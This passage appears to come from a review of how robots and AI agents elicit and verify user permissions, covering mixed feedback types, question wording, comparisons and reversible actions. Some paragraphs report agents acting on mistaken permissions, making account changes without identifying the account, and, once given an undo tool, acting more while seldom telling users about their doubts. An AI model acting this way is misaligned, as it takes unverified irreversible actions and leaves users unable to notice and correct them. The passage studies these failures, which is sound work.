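Recent methods combine questions with other feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits six types of feedback, including descriptions of which features are good or bad, into the model of Jeon and colleagues. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) use several types of feedback to teach a robot about side effects. The robot can ask a person to approve an action, say which of two actions is safer, correct it as it moves, demonstrate a safe action or rate how bad a side effect is. It can also track where the person looks. It asks most often in the kinds of situation where earlier feedback contradicted its predictions, and it chooses the type of feedback based on how much it expects to learn, how much effort it takes the person and how likely she is to respond.

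In four simulated environments, this approach caused no more side effects than the alternatives. When the robot used only one type of feedback, corrections worked best. Approvals and rankings did poorly alone but much better when combined with corrections. Rankings may do poorly alone partly because the software labels the higher-ranked action acceptable and the other unacceptable, even if both are safe or both would break a vase.

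Anand and Saisubramanian allow for people not responding, but assume that any feedback is "immediate and accurate", so their results don't show whether mixing types of feedback protects against mistaken answers. Mixing them might help, because someone who wrongly permits a robot to move a box may still stop it when she sees it pick the box up. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that methods tested only on simulated feedback may fail when real people give inconsistent or biased feedback.

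### Asking a better question

Users sometimes give a wrong permission because they are mistaken about a fact. A user may say the robot can throw a box away because she thinks it is empty, but the robot can look inside. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave software agents requests like "delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", when the folder's record showed one item. A group of 27 earlier models carried out such requests 28 percent of the time, and the newest Claude and GPT models never did. The earlier models acted 67 percent of the time when the request left out the false claim, so telling an agent the reason for a permission can help it notice a mistake.

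An AI that asks "Do you mind if I move the box?" leaves out how far and for how long. Stating the range of distances and times has the best support from experiments in which people answered about their own preferences, such as those on swing weighting and CD players. But those experiments measured weights and prices, so they don't show how many wrong permissions a more precise question would prevent.

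The robot can also show her what would happen. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues generate "what if?" scenarios for a person to judge, so that the agent can learn which situations are unsafe before it gets into one. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues report that people found it helpful to explore how their preferences affected the outcomes, but didn't want to put in effort that seemed unnecessary. People may find a display helpful and still answer incorrectly. The people who failed to reject 21 percent of conflicting changes had seen a demonstration of each change.

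When features interact, the robot has to ask about combinations, because the user's answers about each feature can all be true without showing whether she minds the combination. This needn't take many questions. In the example with the switch, only four plans could be best, so the robot could choose one and ask about all of its changes together. Suppose a plan has a 24 percent chance of including something the user minds, and she judges whole plans correctly 90 percent of the time. If she approves it, the chance falls to 3.4 percent, assuming this judgment is independent of her earlier answers. But if she has forgotten that one of the boxes contains glass, she will probably approve the plan too. The evidence for such a check is mainly this kind of arithmetic and simulations.

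Accepting "I don't know" does little harm when the robot treats unknown features as locked. If half of all wrong permissions became "I don't know", the risk in the plan with ten changes would fall from 24 to 13 percent. This benefit depends on people noticing their uncertainty and on the software interpreting the reply correctly. Interpretation made a large difference with simulated drivers. After an "I don't know", the robot can ask a more specific question, but this helps only if the answer could settle the matter. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, two customers had the same name and postcode. The two newest models tested made 14 account changes after questioning whether they had the right account. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the account, and ten followed an answer that could not have identified it.

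### Checking permissions with comparisons

The robot can also check a user's answer by asking her to compare plans. If she says she doesn't mind a dirty carpet but prefers a 20-minute route around it to an 8-minute route across it, the robot should doubt her answer. The options have to include the slow, safe route, because when both plans damage something, her choice shows only which damage she minds less.

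Comparisons can be wrong too, however. People in the kidney study departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, about as often as answers were wrong in the permission example. Choices can also be wrong in a consistent direction. The prominence effect suggests that a user comparing two routes may give speed too much weight if she considers it the main point of the task.

Using only comparisons would also take many more questions than asking for the weights directly. Each comparison rules out about half of the possible reward functions at best. To find ten weights to within a tenth of their ranges, a robot would need at least 34 perfectly chosen comparisons, all answered correctly. If 10 percent of the answers were wrong, each answer would carry about half as much information, and the minimum would rise to about 63. Ten direct questions would produce ten imperfect weights. Cash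 and Oppenheimer found reported weights almost as useful as 14 observed choices.

Comparisons do have an advantage when people find a task hard. Ghosal and colleagues found comparisons more informative than demonstrations when simulated people made many mistakes, but less informative when they made few. A reasonable compromise is to ask about features first and save comparisons for the permissions that could do the most damage if wrong.

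### Changes the user can reverse

All of these checks will miss some mistakes, so it helps if the robot can undo what it does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two earlier approaches. One penalises an agent for actions, such as breaking a vase, that make some situations unreachable. The other uses the order in which events usually happen to learn which actions can't be reversed.

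Zhang and colleagues let a robot ask whether it may open a door if it closes the door again before finishing. In their test, closing the door took only one extra step, so the robot had little reason to ask whether it could stay open and asked about a carpet instead. Being able to undo a change can therefore reduce the number of questions a robot needs to ask, as well as limit damage.

A user can reverse an AI's change only if they find out about it in time. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier models an undo tool. Models that had held back without it became more willing to act when there was a second matching record, but no more open about what they had done. Of the 12 that acted in this situation, 11 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the cases.

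Users also need a way to object without waiting for a question. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked alongside a robot. The feedback they volunteered was more sensitive to safety violations than their answers to the system's questions, though they volunteered less of it. One suggested reason is that the wording of the questions didn't prompt a strong complaint when the robot came too close.
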